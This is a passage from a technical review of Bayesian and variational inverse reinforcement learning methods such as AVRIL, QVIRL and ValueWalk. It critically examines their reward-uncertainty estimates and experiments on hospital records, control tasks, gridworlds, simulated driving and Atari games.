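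The study also shows that higher agreement with clinicians' decisions does not always mean better care. The learned policy matched 63.4% of sedative decisions for patients who needed a breathing tube more than once, whose care Yu and colleagues class as non-expert. It matched 44.5% for patients who needed the tube once and then passed their breathing trials.

### Three simulated control tasks

Chan and van der Schaar also tested AVRIL on CartPole, Lunar Lander and Acrobot, in which linked joints have to swing up to a given height. The expert in each task was a pre-trained reinforcement learning agent. Each method learned from 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories drawn from a pool of 1,000. Chan and van der Schaar then ran the learned policy for 300 episodes in the simulator, and repeated the procedure ten times with new demonstrations and new starting weights.

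The AVRIL experiments used only every 20th step of the demonstrations in CartPole and Acrobot, and every fifth in Lunar Lander, to make the tasks harder. A 500-step CartPole episode thus supplies about 25 recorded actions. This thinning could affect AVRIL's reward more than its policy. If the "next state" in a record is the next retained step instead of the next simulator step, the implied reward covers 20 steps of behaviour but discounts the future by only one step. The paper doesn't specify which next state it used.

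AVRIL reached the expert's level on all three tasks within the 15 trajectories. It was competitive with the other methods throughout, but some dedicated imitation methods reached that level with fewer trajectories. Chan and van der Schaar present these results as curves, without a table of scores. They note that every method reaches the expert's level with enough data, so the tasks mainly compare how many trajectories each method needs.

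Running the policies live is a stronger test than matching logged actions, since a policy has to recover from its own mistakes. But the scores don't show whether AVRIL inferred the right reward, because its Q-network can copy the expert while implying a reward of zero throughout. The simulators contain the true rewards, but Chan and van der Schaar don't compare them with the learned ones for the control tasks.

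### Retraining on the learned reward

To test the reward AVRIL learned from the hospital data, Chan and van der Schaar treated it as the true reward and trained a new Q-network on it offline. The new policy's accuracy was 0.875 with two options and 0.718 with four. Both figures are below those of AVRIL's own policy and slightly above those of behavioural cloning, though the differences from behavioural cloning are no larger than about the stated errors.

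This is the most informative of the hospital tests because it shows that the learned reward contains information for choosing actions. If the reward were zero everywhere, the new network would have no basis for preferring one action to another, and its AUC should be close to 0.5. The actual AUC was 0.904 in one task and 0.864 in the other.

But a reward can pass this test without representing anyone's goals. If it gave 1 for whatever a doctor would usually do and 0 for anything else, retraining on it would recover the doctors' policy, even though the reward would contain nothing about why they chose those treatments. A more demanding test would retrain in an environment with different dynamics, where a reward that only labels the usual action should fail, but this is difficult to do with hospital records alone.

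Chan and van der Schaar attribute the gap between AVRIL and the retrained policy to the known difficulty of offline reinforcement learning on a learned reward, which is partly why they learn the policy and the reward together. The gap could also arise because the reward leaves out something that AVRIL's Q-network learned, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Blood oxygen and blood pressure

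One plot shows the learned reward for an otherwise average patient as blood oxygen varies. When oxygen falls below the intensive-care average, the reward for ventilating rises well above the reward for not ventilating. This makes medical sense. But doctors ventilate patients who are short of oxygen, so a behavioural cloning model would show a similar curve for the probability of ventilation. The plot gives little evidence that AVRIL has learned the doctors' goal as well as their behaviour.

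For the second plot, they made the reward a weighted sum of 23 measurements and left the policy as a neural network. Blood pressure had the largest effect on the reward, and they support this result by citing its importance as a sign of health. Three of the measurements are systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, which rise and fall together, so the data may not determine how to divide the weight among them. A weighted sum also can't represent a healthy range, because it makes higher pressure either always better or always worse.

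The weights are also small, mostly between about −0.04 and 0.04. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and are roughly independent, the reward varies from patient to patient by less than 0.2, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1. This is consistent with the pull towards zero in AVRIL's objective, although the true reward might vary little.

Other answers would have looked just as plausible. Yu and colleagues found that age, heart rate and breathing rate were the most important inputs to their learned policy, and they too gave sensible medical reasons. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the studies covered different decisions and measured importance differently. But a reader who would accept either list on medical grounds can't use plausibility to check the reward.

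### The gridworld's map of uncertainty

The gridworld has 100 squares, with a true reward of 1 in the bottom-right corner and 0 everywhere else. AVRIL stored a separate value for each square instead of using neural networks. Chan and van der Schaar plotted the mean and standard deviation of the learned reward, each on a relative scale.

The mean was highest at the goal, as it should be. But it was also 0.8 on the same scale two squares above the goal and 0.5 at one square in the bottom row, although the true reward at both squares is 0. The standard deviation was relatively high at these squares (0.8 and 0.5), so the method gave some indication that the estimates were unreliable.

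Over the whole grid, the standard deviation was near its maximum where the expert rarely or never went and near its minimum along the expert's main routes. Chan and van der Schaar interpret this as uncertainty due to missing demonstrations. But when each square has a separate value, AVRIL doesn't update the squares that the expert never visited, as Bajgar and colleagues also found on their own grid. The high standard deviations there may therefore only be the starting ones. A test would be to start those squares with a small standard deviation and see whether they keep it.

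Two details suggest that the map does not simply measure how informative the data are. The goal was the most visited square, yet its standard deviation was about half the maximum. This fits the earlier calculation in which the Gaussian widens when the prior keeps the Gaussian's mean away from the implied reward. The standard deviation also falls gradually as visits increase, whereas the simplest version of that calculation gives the same best variance at every recorded state. Squares with few visits get fewer updates, so their variances may not have settled when training stopped.

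The map can't show whether the uncertainty is the right size. Its scale is relative, so readers can't see the actual widths of the credible intervals, and one grid with one true reward is too little to test calibration. A sampled posterior for the same grid would have allowed a comparison.

Chan and van der Schaar did not run any earlier Bayesian IRL method on any of the tasks. They argue that a sampler would have to train a network thousands of times in its inner loop, and each training run takes minutes in the hospital and control tasks. This is a good reason for those tasks, but it is less convincing for the gridworld, where planning is quick and PolicyWalk was designed for this kind of problem. Yu and colleagues had also shown that sampling was feasible on MIMIC-III when the reward had only seven weights.

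### Later applications to real behaviour

Few researchers have since applied Bayesian IRL to records of real behaviour. One exception is *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025), which studied mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards. The data consist of 159 sequences of short behaviours, such as grooming and sniffing, and recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward. The recordings provide a measurement to compare with the inferred reward, which the hospital tests lacked. An earlier study had found that a simulated agent rewarded with the recorded dopamine reproduced the mice's behaviour.

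They treated the current behaviour as the state and the next behaviour as the action, giving ten states and ten actions. The action then determines the next state exactly, so the dynamics are known. Their method, DistIRL, assumes that the reward itself varies randomly from one occasion to the next. It learns the reward distribution by comparing the full distributions of returns under the expert's and learner's policies, whereas most methods compare only averages.

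The mean rewards from the best version had a correlation of around 0.3 with mean dopamine. Rewards inferred from behaviour alone therefore carry some information about dopamine, but they account for only about 9% of the variation. The comparison was not entirely blind, because Wu and colleagues chose the skewed distribution used in the best version knowing that dopamine signals in rodents are skewed.

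DistIRL also matched the spread of the dopamine signal better than a Bayesian IRL baseline did. This comparison is a poor test of the baseline's posterior, which describes a learner's uncertainty about a fixed reward. With enough informative data, the posterior should narrow even if dopamine keeps fluctuating, so there is no reason for its width to match the spread of the signal.

Other recent applications do not compute a full posterior. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers what attackers want with Choi and Kim's MAP search, which returns a single reward. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study, lists two conditions for inferring preferences from clinical records of past treatment: the clinicians' behaviour has to reflect a coherent reward, and the records have to cover enough of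 their decisions.

AVRIL's hospital experiments tested neither condition. MIMIC-III pools the decisions of many doctors over more than a decade, and AVRIL fits one reward to all of them. Katupilla and Lakshminath warn that a single reward fitted to a mixed group may represent nobody in it. They propose a multi-reward sampler but leave testing it on real records, such as driving trajectories, to future work.

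## QVIRL: a distribution over action values

AVRIL represents the expert's Q-values with a single function, which is the main reason its reward uncertainty is unreliable. Bajgar and colleagues presented another variational method, QVIRL (Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning), at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. QVIRL learns a probability distribution over the optimal Q-values and has no separate reward network. It derives the distribution over rewards from the Q-values using the same subtraction as ValueWalk, so its objective doesn't need AVRIL's consistency term.

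QVIRL has no inner loop and uses gradient steps instead of sampling. Outside the Atari games, each training run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. ValueWalk (Bajgar et al., 2024) took hours per run on its control tasks, even with much smaller networks. To get this speed, QVIRL approximates three quantities that have no convenient formula: the value of the next state, the probability of the expert's action, and the distance from the prior in a continuous space.

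### A mean, a spread and an embedding

For each state and action, QVIRL's network outputs the mean of the Q-value, its standard deviation σ, and an embedding e, which is a short list of numbers (four in the experiments). The embeddings determine how strongly any two Q-values are correlated:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_i, Q_j) = \sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

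The constant ℓ sets the scale of distance. With ℓ = 1, embeddings 0.46 apart give a correlation of 0.9, and embeddings 2 apart give 0.14. Training can therefore make two Q-values more correlated by moving their embeddings closer together. The program can compute covariances for any points it needs, so it doesn't have to store one for every pair of points in the environment.

This kernel can't produce negative correlations. That is probably a mild restriction, since the two main sources of correlation between Q-values, described below, both tend to produce positive correlation.

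If the states are few enough to list, QVIRL uses an ordinary multivariate Gaussian instead of the network. When the reward depends only on the state, a Gaussian over all the Q-values would cause numerical problems, so QVIRL works with one value per state, as ValueWalk does.

### Why the correlations matter

With a single recorded next state, the variance of the implied reward is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q, V') + \gamma^2 \sigma_{V'}^2$$

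where Q is the value of the current action and V′ is the value of the next state. Suppose the next state has only one action, both Q-values have a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.9. If they are uncorrelated, the reward has a variance of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. If their correlation is 0.9, the variance is 1.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. The two Q-values are equally uncertain in both cases, but the standard deviation of the reward falls from 1.35 to 0.44. A method that ignored correlations could get every Q-value's spread right and still give credible intervals for the reward that are three times too wide.

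Such correlations are common. In the Bellman equation, an action's value depends on the values of the states it leads to, so uncertainty about a distant goal affects every Q-value on the way there. Also, the expert's choices depend only on the gaps between Q-values in a state. The demonstrations can therefore establish that one action's Q-value is about 1 higher than another's while leaving both values very uncertain.

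When the next state is random, the full formula averages the covariances over pairs of possible next states. Suppose two next states are equally likely, and their values and the current Q-value are all independent with a standard deviation of 1. Uncertainty about the two next-state values partly averages out, so the reward has a variance of 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.41. With one recorded next state, QVIRL would compute 1.81. This error in the variance is in addition to the error in the reward's mean, which affects QVIRL in the same way as ValueWalk.

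### The value of the next state

The value of the next state is the highest of its Q-values. When the Q-values are Gaussian, their maximum generally isn't, so the implied reward isn't Gaussian either. QVIRL uses an approximation from Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*. For two Gaussian variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of the larger one is exactly

$$\mu_1\Phi(\nu) + \mu_2\Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega}$$

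Here ω is the standard deviation of their difference, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. The variance has a similar formula. For more than two actions, the program takes the maximum of the first two values, approximates it as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, takes the maximum of that Gaussian and the third action's value, and so on.

If two actions have independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum of those values has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. Adding a third such action gives an approximate mean of 0.85 and variance of 0.55, compared with the exact figures of 0.85 and 0.56.

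A simpler option, max-mean, uses the value distribution of the action with the highest mean. With two equally good actions, it puts the next state's value at 0 instead of 0.56, so with γ = 0.9 the implied reward is 0.51 too high. The error shrinks as the action values become more correlated, falling to 0.16 at a correlation of 0.9, because there is less to gain from choosing between the actions.

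Bajgar and colleagues checked max-mean on a nine-square grid by applying it to sampled state values. The approximation made no visible difference in seven squares. In the other two, where the best next action was uncertain, it made the reward slightly too high. They used Clark's method for their main results but recommend that anyone reimplementing QVIRL start with max-mean.

The accuracy of Clark's method depends on how well a Gaussian fits the maximum. Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, found that the fit is good when one variable dominates or all are nearly identical, but poor when the true distribution has many peaks or is strongly lopsided. The order in which the program compares the variables also affects the result, but choosing a better order almost never helped noticeably in Hennig's initial experiments.

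Lopsided cases are likely where the values of the expert's usual actions are well known and those of the alternatives are not. Suppose one action is worth exactly 0, and an untried action's value has mean −3 and standard deviation 4. The maximum of the two values can't be below 0. Clark's Gaussian has the correct mean (0.52) and standard deviation (1.33), but it puts 35% probability below 0. This error carries over to the tails of the implied reward.

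### The probability of the expert's action

The Boltzmann likelihood gives the probability of an action for known Q-values, but QVIRL has a distribution over Q-values, so it needs to average that probability over the distribution. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) explain in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* that this average has no closed form, and that estimating it by sampling can be slow and noisy. They avoid the problem by replacing the exponential formula with one that is easier to average. In inverse reinforcement learning, this would mean changing the model of the expert.

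QVIRL keeps the Boltzmann model and uses an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, who developed it for image classifiers and similar networks:

$$\bar p(a \mid s) \approx \left[\sum_{a'} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a - \mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{3}{\pi^2}\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_a - Q_{a'})}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

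The formula shrinks the gap between two mean Q-values more when the gap is more uncertain. Suppose β is 1, one action's mean Q-value is 1 higher than the other's, and both Q-values have a standard deviation of 1. If the Q-values are independent, the action with the higher mean is chosen with probability 0.69. If their correlation is 0.9, the gap is much more certain and the probability is 0.73, about the same as for a gap known exactly.

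The formula is accurate with two actions. Bajgar and colleagues compared it with averages over 10,000 samples and found a reasonably good match, which got worse as the correlation fell. Daunizeau had already derived the same approximation in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017). It is slightly overconfident because its constant, 3/π², is about 0.30, lower than the 0.37 that best fitted his simulations. He found errors below 2% in a simulation with three options.

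That simulation gave all three options the same variance, and the error is larger in a case with unequal variances. In this example, β = 1, two actions have known Q-values of 2 and 0, and a third has a Q-value with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The third action's true average probability is 0.27, but the formula gives 0.21. The three approximate probabilities add up to 0.985, which is why Lu and colleagues rescale theirs to sum to one. QVIRL's published formula doesn't include this step, though rescaling would barely change the 0.21 here. Most of the QVIRL experiments involve four or more actions, and untried actions will often be much more uncertain than the expert's usual ones.

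Bajgar and colleagues also tried sampling during training. It made training unstable and never gave competitive results, although they didn't tune it extensively because it was so slow.

### Averaging before taking the logarithm

For a finite problem, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \bar p(a \mid s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big)$$

where q(R) is the implied distribution over rewards and p(R) is the prior. This resembles the ELBO with its sign reversed, but the ELBO averages the logarithm of the probability, while QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average. Bajgar and colleagues call the loss "ELBO-like" and don't analyse the difference. A short calculation shows that it can matter a lot.

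The example is a one-step problem with two actions, so the Q-values are the rewards. The gap between the two Q-values has a standard normal prior, and β is 1. The table shows which variance of the gap is optimal under each objective after 100 recorded choices.

| Expert's choices | ELBO | QVIRL's objective |
|---|---|---|
| First action 100 times | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| First action 73 times, second 27 times | 0.05 | 0.79 |

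When the expert always makes the same choice, the two objectives agree. When the expert is inconsistent, QVIRL's objective leaves the gap almost as uncertain as it was under the prior. A gap of exactly 1 and a gap with mean 1.27 and variance 2 both give the first action an average probability of 73%, so the average probability can't distinguish them. In effect, QVIRL's objective allows the gap to differ from choice to choice, whereas Bayes' rule uses one fixed gap for all 100. The variance therefore levels off at about 0.77 however many choices the log contains.

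Variational methods usually understate uncertainty, but this effect would overstate it. It arises only when the data contain many conflicting choices in the same or similar states. In QVIRL's main comparison with sampled posteriors, the learner had at most 25 recorded steps on a grid of 64 squares, so the comparison provides little evidence about this case. Large logs from many different doctors could well contain such conflicts.

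### Distance from the prior in a continuous space

On a small grid, QVIRL computes the KL divergence exactly, over every state and action. In a continuous space there are infinitely many points. QVIRL instead uses a Gaussian process prior and computes the divergence at the points in each training batch, which can include transitions from sources other than the expert:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}} = \frac{\lambda}{|B_{\text{all}}|}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R_{B_{\text{all}}})\,\|\,p(R_{B_{\text{all}}})\big) - \sum_{(s,a)\in B_{\text{expert}}} \log \bar p(a \mid s)$$

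B_expert is a batch of expert records, and B_all also includes auxiliary records. The divergence covers all the rewards in the batch jointly, so a prior that makes similar rewards more likely in similar states has a direct effect, unlike in AVRIL. QVIRL can also use the last step of an episode, which AVRIL leaves out, by setting γ to zero for that step so that the reward equals the Q-value.

Bajgar and colleagues write that AVRIL's posterior is extremely sensitive to its λ and that QVIRL "has no such hyperparameter". This is right on small grids, but in continuous tasks the loss above contains a weight that they also call λ, and they acknowledge elsewhere that introducing it is unfortunate.

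AVRIL's λ ties its two networks together, and setting it too high can collapse the reward distribution to a point. QVIRL's λ sets the balance between the prior and the data. Multiplying the prior term by ten has the same effect on the solution as counting each demonstration as a tenth of one. QVIRL's λ can't cause the same collapse, because the KL penalty grows without limit as the distribution narrows.

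The right weight also depends on the amount of data. If a space had N points with independent rewards, and each batch contained b of the n expert records, matching the balance in Bayes' rule would require λ = bN/n. With b = 64 and N = 1,000, λ should be 64 for 1,000 records and 6.4 for 10,000. A continuous space has no such N, so the user has to choose λ some other way. Bajgar and colleagues state that QVIRL is robust to this weighting, but they report no test of different weights and don't give the value they used. They mention that computing the divergence at a fixed set of learned points could keep the balance in Bayes' rule, though it is difficult to cover a high-dimensional space with such points.

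### Which data QVIRL needs

QVIRL can run with known dynamics, a simulator or recorded transitions. It averages exactly over next states in the gridworlds, but in continuous tasks it normally uses the one recorded next state. It can also learn from the expert's demonstrations alone, but Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding auxiliary transitions and include demonstration-only results mostly for a fair comparison with earlier methods.

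Without them, QVIRL shares two of AVRIL's weaknesses. The prior term covers only the expert's states and actions, so the reward distribution elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates. The network can also fit the expert's choices by giving untried actions extremely low Q-values, while the implied rewards of the recorded actions still match the prior.

When a transition shows where an untried action leads, the prior term includes that action's reward. Suppose there are four actions, and the expert's has a Q-value of 0. The three untried ones each have a Q-value of −5 and lead to states worth 0, so their implied rewards are −5. Under a standard normal prior, the mean of each of these rewards adds 12.5 to the KL divergence. Raising the three Q-values to −2 reduces this to 2 each. It also lowers the probability of the expert's action from 0.98 to 0.71, but that adds only 0.32 to the loss.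 One observation is therefore not enough to justify extreme rewards, as one would expect from Bayes' rule.

Auxiliary transitions collected by running the apprentice's current policy may add little, because an apprentice that imitates the expert well will mostly visit states near the expert's path. A fixed log of more varied behaviour may be more informative about the rest of the environment. QVIRL doesn't need the inner loop in any setting, but it still requires interaction with the environment unless such a log already exists.

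A small gridworld in the paper shows how a learner can use its uncertainty to avoid risk. The learner knows every reward almost exactly except that of one square, for which its prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. It sees one demonstration, which is consistent with an expert who avoids that square and with one who is willing to cross it. From a nearby corner, a policy based on the mean reward crosses the unknown square, because that route is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the learner subtracts two standard deviations from the reward, crossing is worth 2.7, so it takes the detour. QVIRL's posterior for the square was close to ValueWalk's.

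### The Gaussian shape and the choice of prior

QVIRL assumes that the Q-values are jointly Gaussian, and its approximations make the rewards Gaussian too. Bajgar and colleagues compared its results with ValueWalk's samples on another nine-square grid. QVIRL's state values matched the samples well. The sampled rewards were visibly less Gaussian, often with a longer tail on the low side, although QVIRL roughly matched their means and variances. When the low tail is longer, a symmetric distribution with the right variance will tend to understate the probability of very bad rewards, which matters most to a cautious learner. A Gaussian also can't represent multiple peaks. Bajgar and colleagues suggest transforming the Gaussian to allow for skewness, but don't test this.

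The prior also needs care. Bajgar and colleagues set its standard deviation to 50 in Lunar Lander and 1 in a simulated highway-driving task, to match the rough size of the true rewards. Someone working with real records wouldn't know that size. Training then adjusts the prior's standard deviation and its measure of similarity along with the rest of the model. It can therefore reduce the KL term by moving the prior towards the posterior, so the prior constrains the result less.

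For Atari, QVIRL uses a prior that was fixed in advance and designed by hand for each game. The prior treats two screens as similar if small patches of the image match, if the same things are moving, or if the overall layout is alike. This is a reasonable way to use knowledge of the game, but a new kind of image would need a new design.

### Supplying the rationality coefficient

The user also has to supply β, the assumed reliability of the expert. In the main experiments, QVIRL used the same β that had generated the demonstrations, so this assumption was exactly correct.

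In a separate gridworld experiment, Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with wrong values of β. They chose four values, ranging from a nearly random expert to a nearly optimal one, and trained QVIRL on each expert's demonstrations under each of the four assumed values. They repeated this over 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probability that the learner and the expert each gave to the truly best action.

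With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less reliable expert than the real one. A lower β makes each choice weaker evidence, which presumably helps avoid inferring too much from a few actions. With more data, this advantage faded and using the correct β mattered more. Overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it.

This test measures how well the learner predicts actions, not how accurate its reward distribution is. A learner that halves β can predict the same behaviour by doubling the rewards, as far as the prior allows, so it could predict well even if its credible intervals are on the wrong scale. A human expert has no true β that could be given to the learner. Bajgar and colleagues suggest inferring β together with the Q-values in future work.

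## Tests against sampled posteriors and in larger environments

On a small grid, ValueWalk can draw thousands of samples from the exact posterior, so researchers can check a variational method's credible intervals against these samples. No such reference exists for larger environments, so researchers instead measure how well the apprentice policy performs, how well it predicts the expert's actions, or how much a learner gains from choosing its own demonstrations.

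### Two nine-square grids

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues ran ValueWalk and AVRIL on the smallest grid from their speed tests, where the goal is worth 10 and an unsafe square is worth −30. The prior on each reward had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Nearly all of ValueWalk's samples gave the unsafe square a lower reward than the two squares below it, a difference that explains why the expert walked around it. AVRIL's posteriors were far narrower than ValueWalk's for some squares, and the true rewards of the goal and the unsafe square were extremely unlikely under them.

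Giving AVRIL the dynamics let it learn about the unsafe square, which the expert never entered, but its posteriors were still much narrower than ValueWalk's. This fits the explanation that AVRIL's overconfidence comes from its single Q-function, not from the missing dynamics.

AVRIL took 43 seconds to converge on this grid. At its measured rate, ValueWalk would collect about 215 effective samples in that time, so AVRIL has little speed advantage on a problem this small.

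In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues repeated the comparison on another nine-square grid, with a goal worth 100 and a prior standard deviation of 66. They again gave AVRIL the dynamics. With λ = 0.2, nearly all its reward distributions stayed centred near zero. In five of the nine squares, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2, compared with 40 to 64 in ValueWalk's samples. AVRIL's intervals for those squares were therefore at least 200 times too narrow. AVRIL still predicted the expert's actions well, because gaps of a few units between Q-values are enough to predict them.

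They also tried two other values of λ:

| λ | AVRIL's reward posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Essentially the prior |
| 0.2 | Standard deviation below 0.2 in five of nine squares |
| 0.5 | Standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of nine squares |

This kind of collapse is predictable from the form of AVRIL's objective, so the evidence for it does not come only from experiments by the designers of a rival method. But the exact threshold may depend on how they modified AVRIL. In the earlier simple calculation, the collapse occurs at λ = 1 with one consistency term per prior term, and at λ = 0.2 with five.

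The description of the 2026 version leaves this ratio unclear. The printed formula also sums probability densities, whereas the original objective sums their logarithms. This is probably a misprint, but if the code did the same, the objective would favour complete collapse at any positive λ, and the test would not be a fair test of AVRIL.

### One hundred random grids

The most informative test of posterior accuracy used 100 random grids of 64 squares. Bajgar and colleagues drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and used the same distribution as the learners' prior. The learners received five demonstrations of five steps each, from an expert with β = 2. For each grid, 5,000 ValueWalk samples served as the reference.

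The λ used for AVRIL was the value that brought its posterior closest to ValueWalk's on ten other grids. Ordinary users can't choose λ this way because they would already need to know the correct posterior.

The comparison uses five measures:

- The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn a method's distribution for a reward into ValueWalk's.
- The log density shows how probable the true reward was under the posterior. Higher is better.
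- Reward coverage is the share of squares whose true reward falls inside the method's 90% credible interval.
- Policy coverage is the same share for the probabilities with which the expert chooses each action.
- The total variation distance compares a method's average predicted policy with ValueWalk's. It is half the sum of the differences in action probabilities, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

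| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density of true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| Reward coverage | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Policy coverage | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

AVRIL's 90% intervals missed the true reward nearly half the time, while QVIRL's coverage was almost exactly right. But because the true rewards came from the learner's own prior, a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have 90% coverage. Its average log density would be −2.517, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's, because 25 recorded steps provide little information about 64 rewards. Coverage and log density show that QVIRL isn't overconfident on these grids, but they are weak measures of how much it learned.

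The Wasserstein distance is better evidence that QVIRL learned roughly the right posterior. By the same measure, AVRIL seems to do worse than the prior. For a normal prior with standard deviation σ, the Wasserstein distance between prior and posterior is at most σ√(2K), where K is their KL divergence. If ValueWalk's posterior is well calibrated, the gap in log density implies an average K of about 0.085. With σ = 3, the prior's average distance from ValueWalk's posterior is then at most about 3 × √0.17 = 1.24, compared with 1.704 for AVRIL.

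This is odd, because AVRIL returns nearly the prior when λ is small, so a thorough search over λ should have found a value that did at least as well. The search may not have included small enough values. A smaller λ would also have greatly improved AVRIL's coverage, but only because AVRIL would have learned less.

QVIRL's predicted actions were only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's were. A total variation distance of 0.207 could change a predicted probability from 0.60 to 0.39. The reward measures are also calculated separately for each square, so they don't test whether QVIRL captures correlations between the rewards of different squares.

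The group that designed ValueWalk and QVIRL ran all of these comparisons with sampled posteriors. QVIRL was only presented in August 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat them.

### Returns on the random grids

Bajgar and colleagues then used each method's reward posterior to plan two policies. One maximises the average return over the posterior, and the other the CVaR, here the average return under the worst 10% of rewards. The table scores each policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior. On each grid, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. Scores under the posterior can exceed 100 because they use rewards other than the true one.

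| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Posterior CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best for true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's mean policy came close to ValueWalk's, with a gap of 4.6 under the true reward, less than twice the combined standard error. AVRIL's mean policy did worse than acting at random. This test planned that policy from AVRIL's reward distribution, whereas Chan and van der Schaar take the apprentice policy from the Q-network. The result therefore shows that AVRIL's inferred rewards were misleading, but it does not measure how well its usual apprentice policy performs.

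The results for risk-averse policies are less encouraging for QVIRL. Planning for CVaR instead of the mean reward raised its score in the worst 10% of cases by only 0.7, well within the error, and lowered its posterior average by 16.8. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL estimates the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. Even with ValueWalk's samples, planning for CVaR gained only 2.2 points in the worst cases, so caution may not help much in this task.

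The best policy for the true reward scored poorly under the posterior because it crosses squares where the demonstrations provide little information about the reward. The learner can't rule out very bad rewards there, even though the true rewards are harmless.

### Control tasks and simulated driving

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues tested ValueWalk on CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, using the same expert demonstrations as the original AVRIL experiments. They took the comparison methods' returns from the AVRIL paper. ValueWalk reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, although both were close to it with 15 demonstrations.

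They attribute the difference to ValueWalk's Bayesian treatment of the Q-values, and support this by testing how well each method predicts the expert's actions in 100 held-out trajectories. ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more certain with more demonstrations. AVRIL's accuracy improved consistently only on Lunar Lander, where its average log-probability started at about −10. This corresponds to a probability of 0.00005 for the expert's action, compared with 0.25 for a random guess among the four actions. AVRIL's predictions also tended to become less certain with more data. This pattern suggests that AVRIL overfits when it has few demonstrations.

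Network size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since AVRIL performed about the same or worse with networks as small as ValueWalk's. But ValueWalk also differed from AVRIL in combining thousands of sampled networks and in using a prior that favoured smooth rewards, on a scale that Bajgar and colleagues chose by hand for each task. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the benefit of inferring a posterior.

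ValueWalk's better results came at the cost of 2 to 19 hours of training per run, against minutes for AVRIL and, later, QVIRL.

Garg and colleagues, a separate group, compared IQ-Learn with AVRIL and three other imitation methods on the same three tasks. IQ-Learn clearly outperformed them all, and came near the expert's level on CartPole with only one demonstration. IQ-Learn has no posterior, so this shows that a learner can get a good policy from very little data without Bayesian inference. The 2024 study did not compare ValueWalk with IQ-Learn.

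The 2026 experiments included that kind of comparison, testing QVIRL against AVRIL, behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn and an ensemble of IQ-Learn models. They used Lunar Lander and Highway, a simulator of driving on a busy multi-lane road. There, the agent observes its own position and speed and those of the four nearest cars, and it can change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

QVIRL reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. It also predicted held-out actions well after a single demonstration, while the others overfitted at first. Its advantage in returns disappeared quickly, as all the methods reached the expert's level with 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and three on Highway. Behavioural cloning is a simpler choice for someone who has that much data and only needs a policy.

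QVIRL can add transitions from runs of its own apprentice policy to the expert data, which requires a simulator. Bajgar and colleagues say that some of their results use only expert data, but they don't identify which. If QVIRL used simulator data on these tasks, part of its lead over methods trained only on expert data could come from the extra transitions.

### Atari games

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on images by training it on 20 demonstrations each of Pong and Space Invaders. The input was four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels. The expert chose its actions with Boltzmann probabilities from a previously trained network. The table gives the mean game score and the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations, with standard errors. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

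| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
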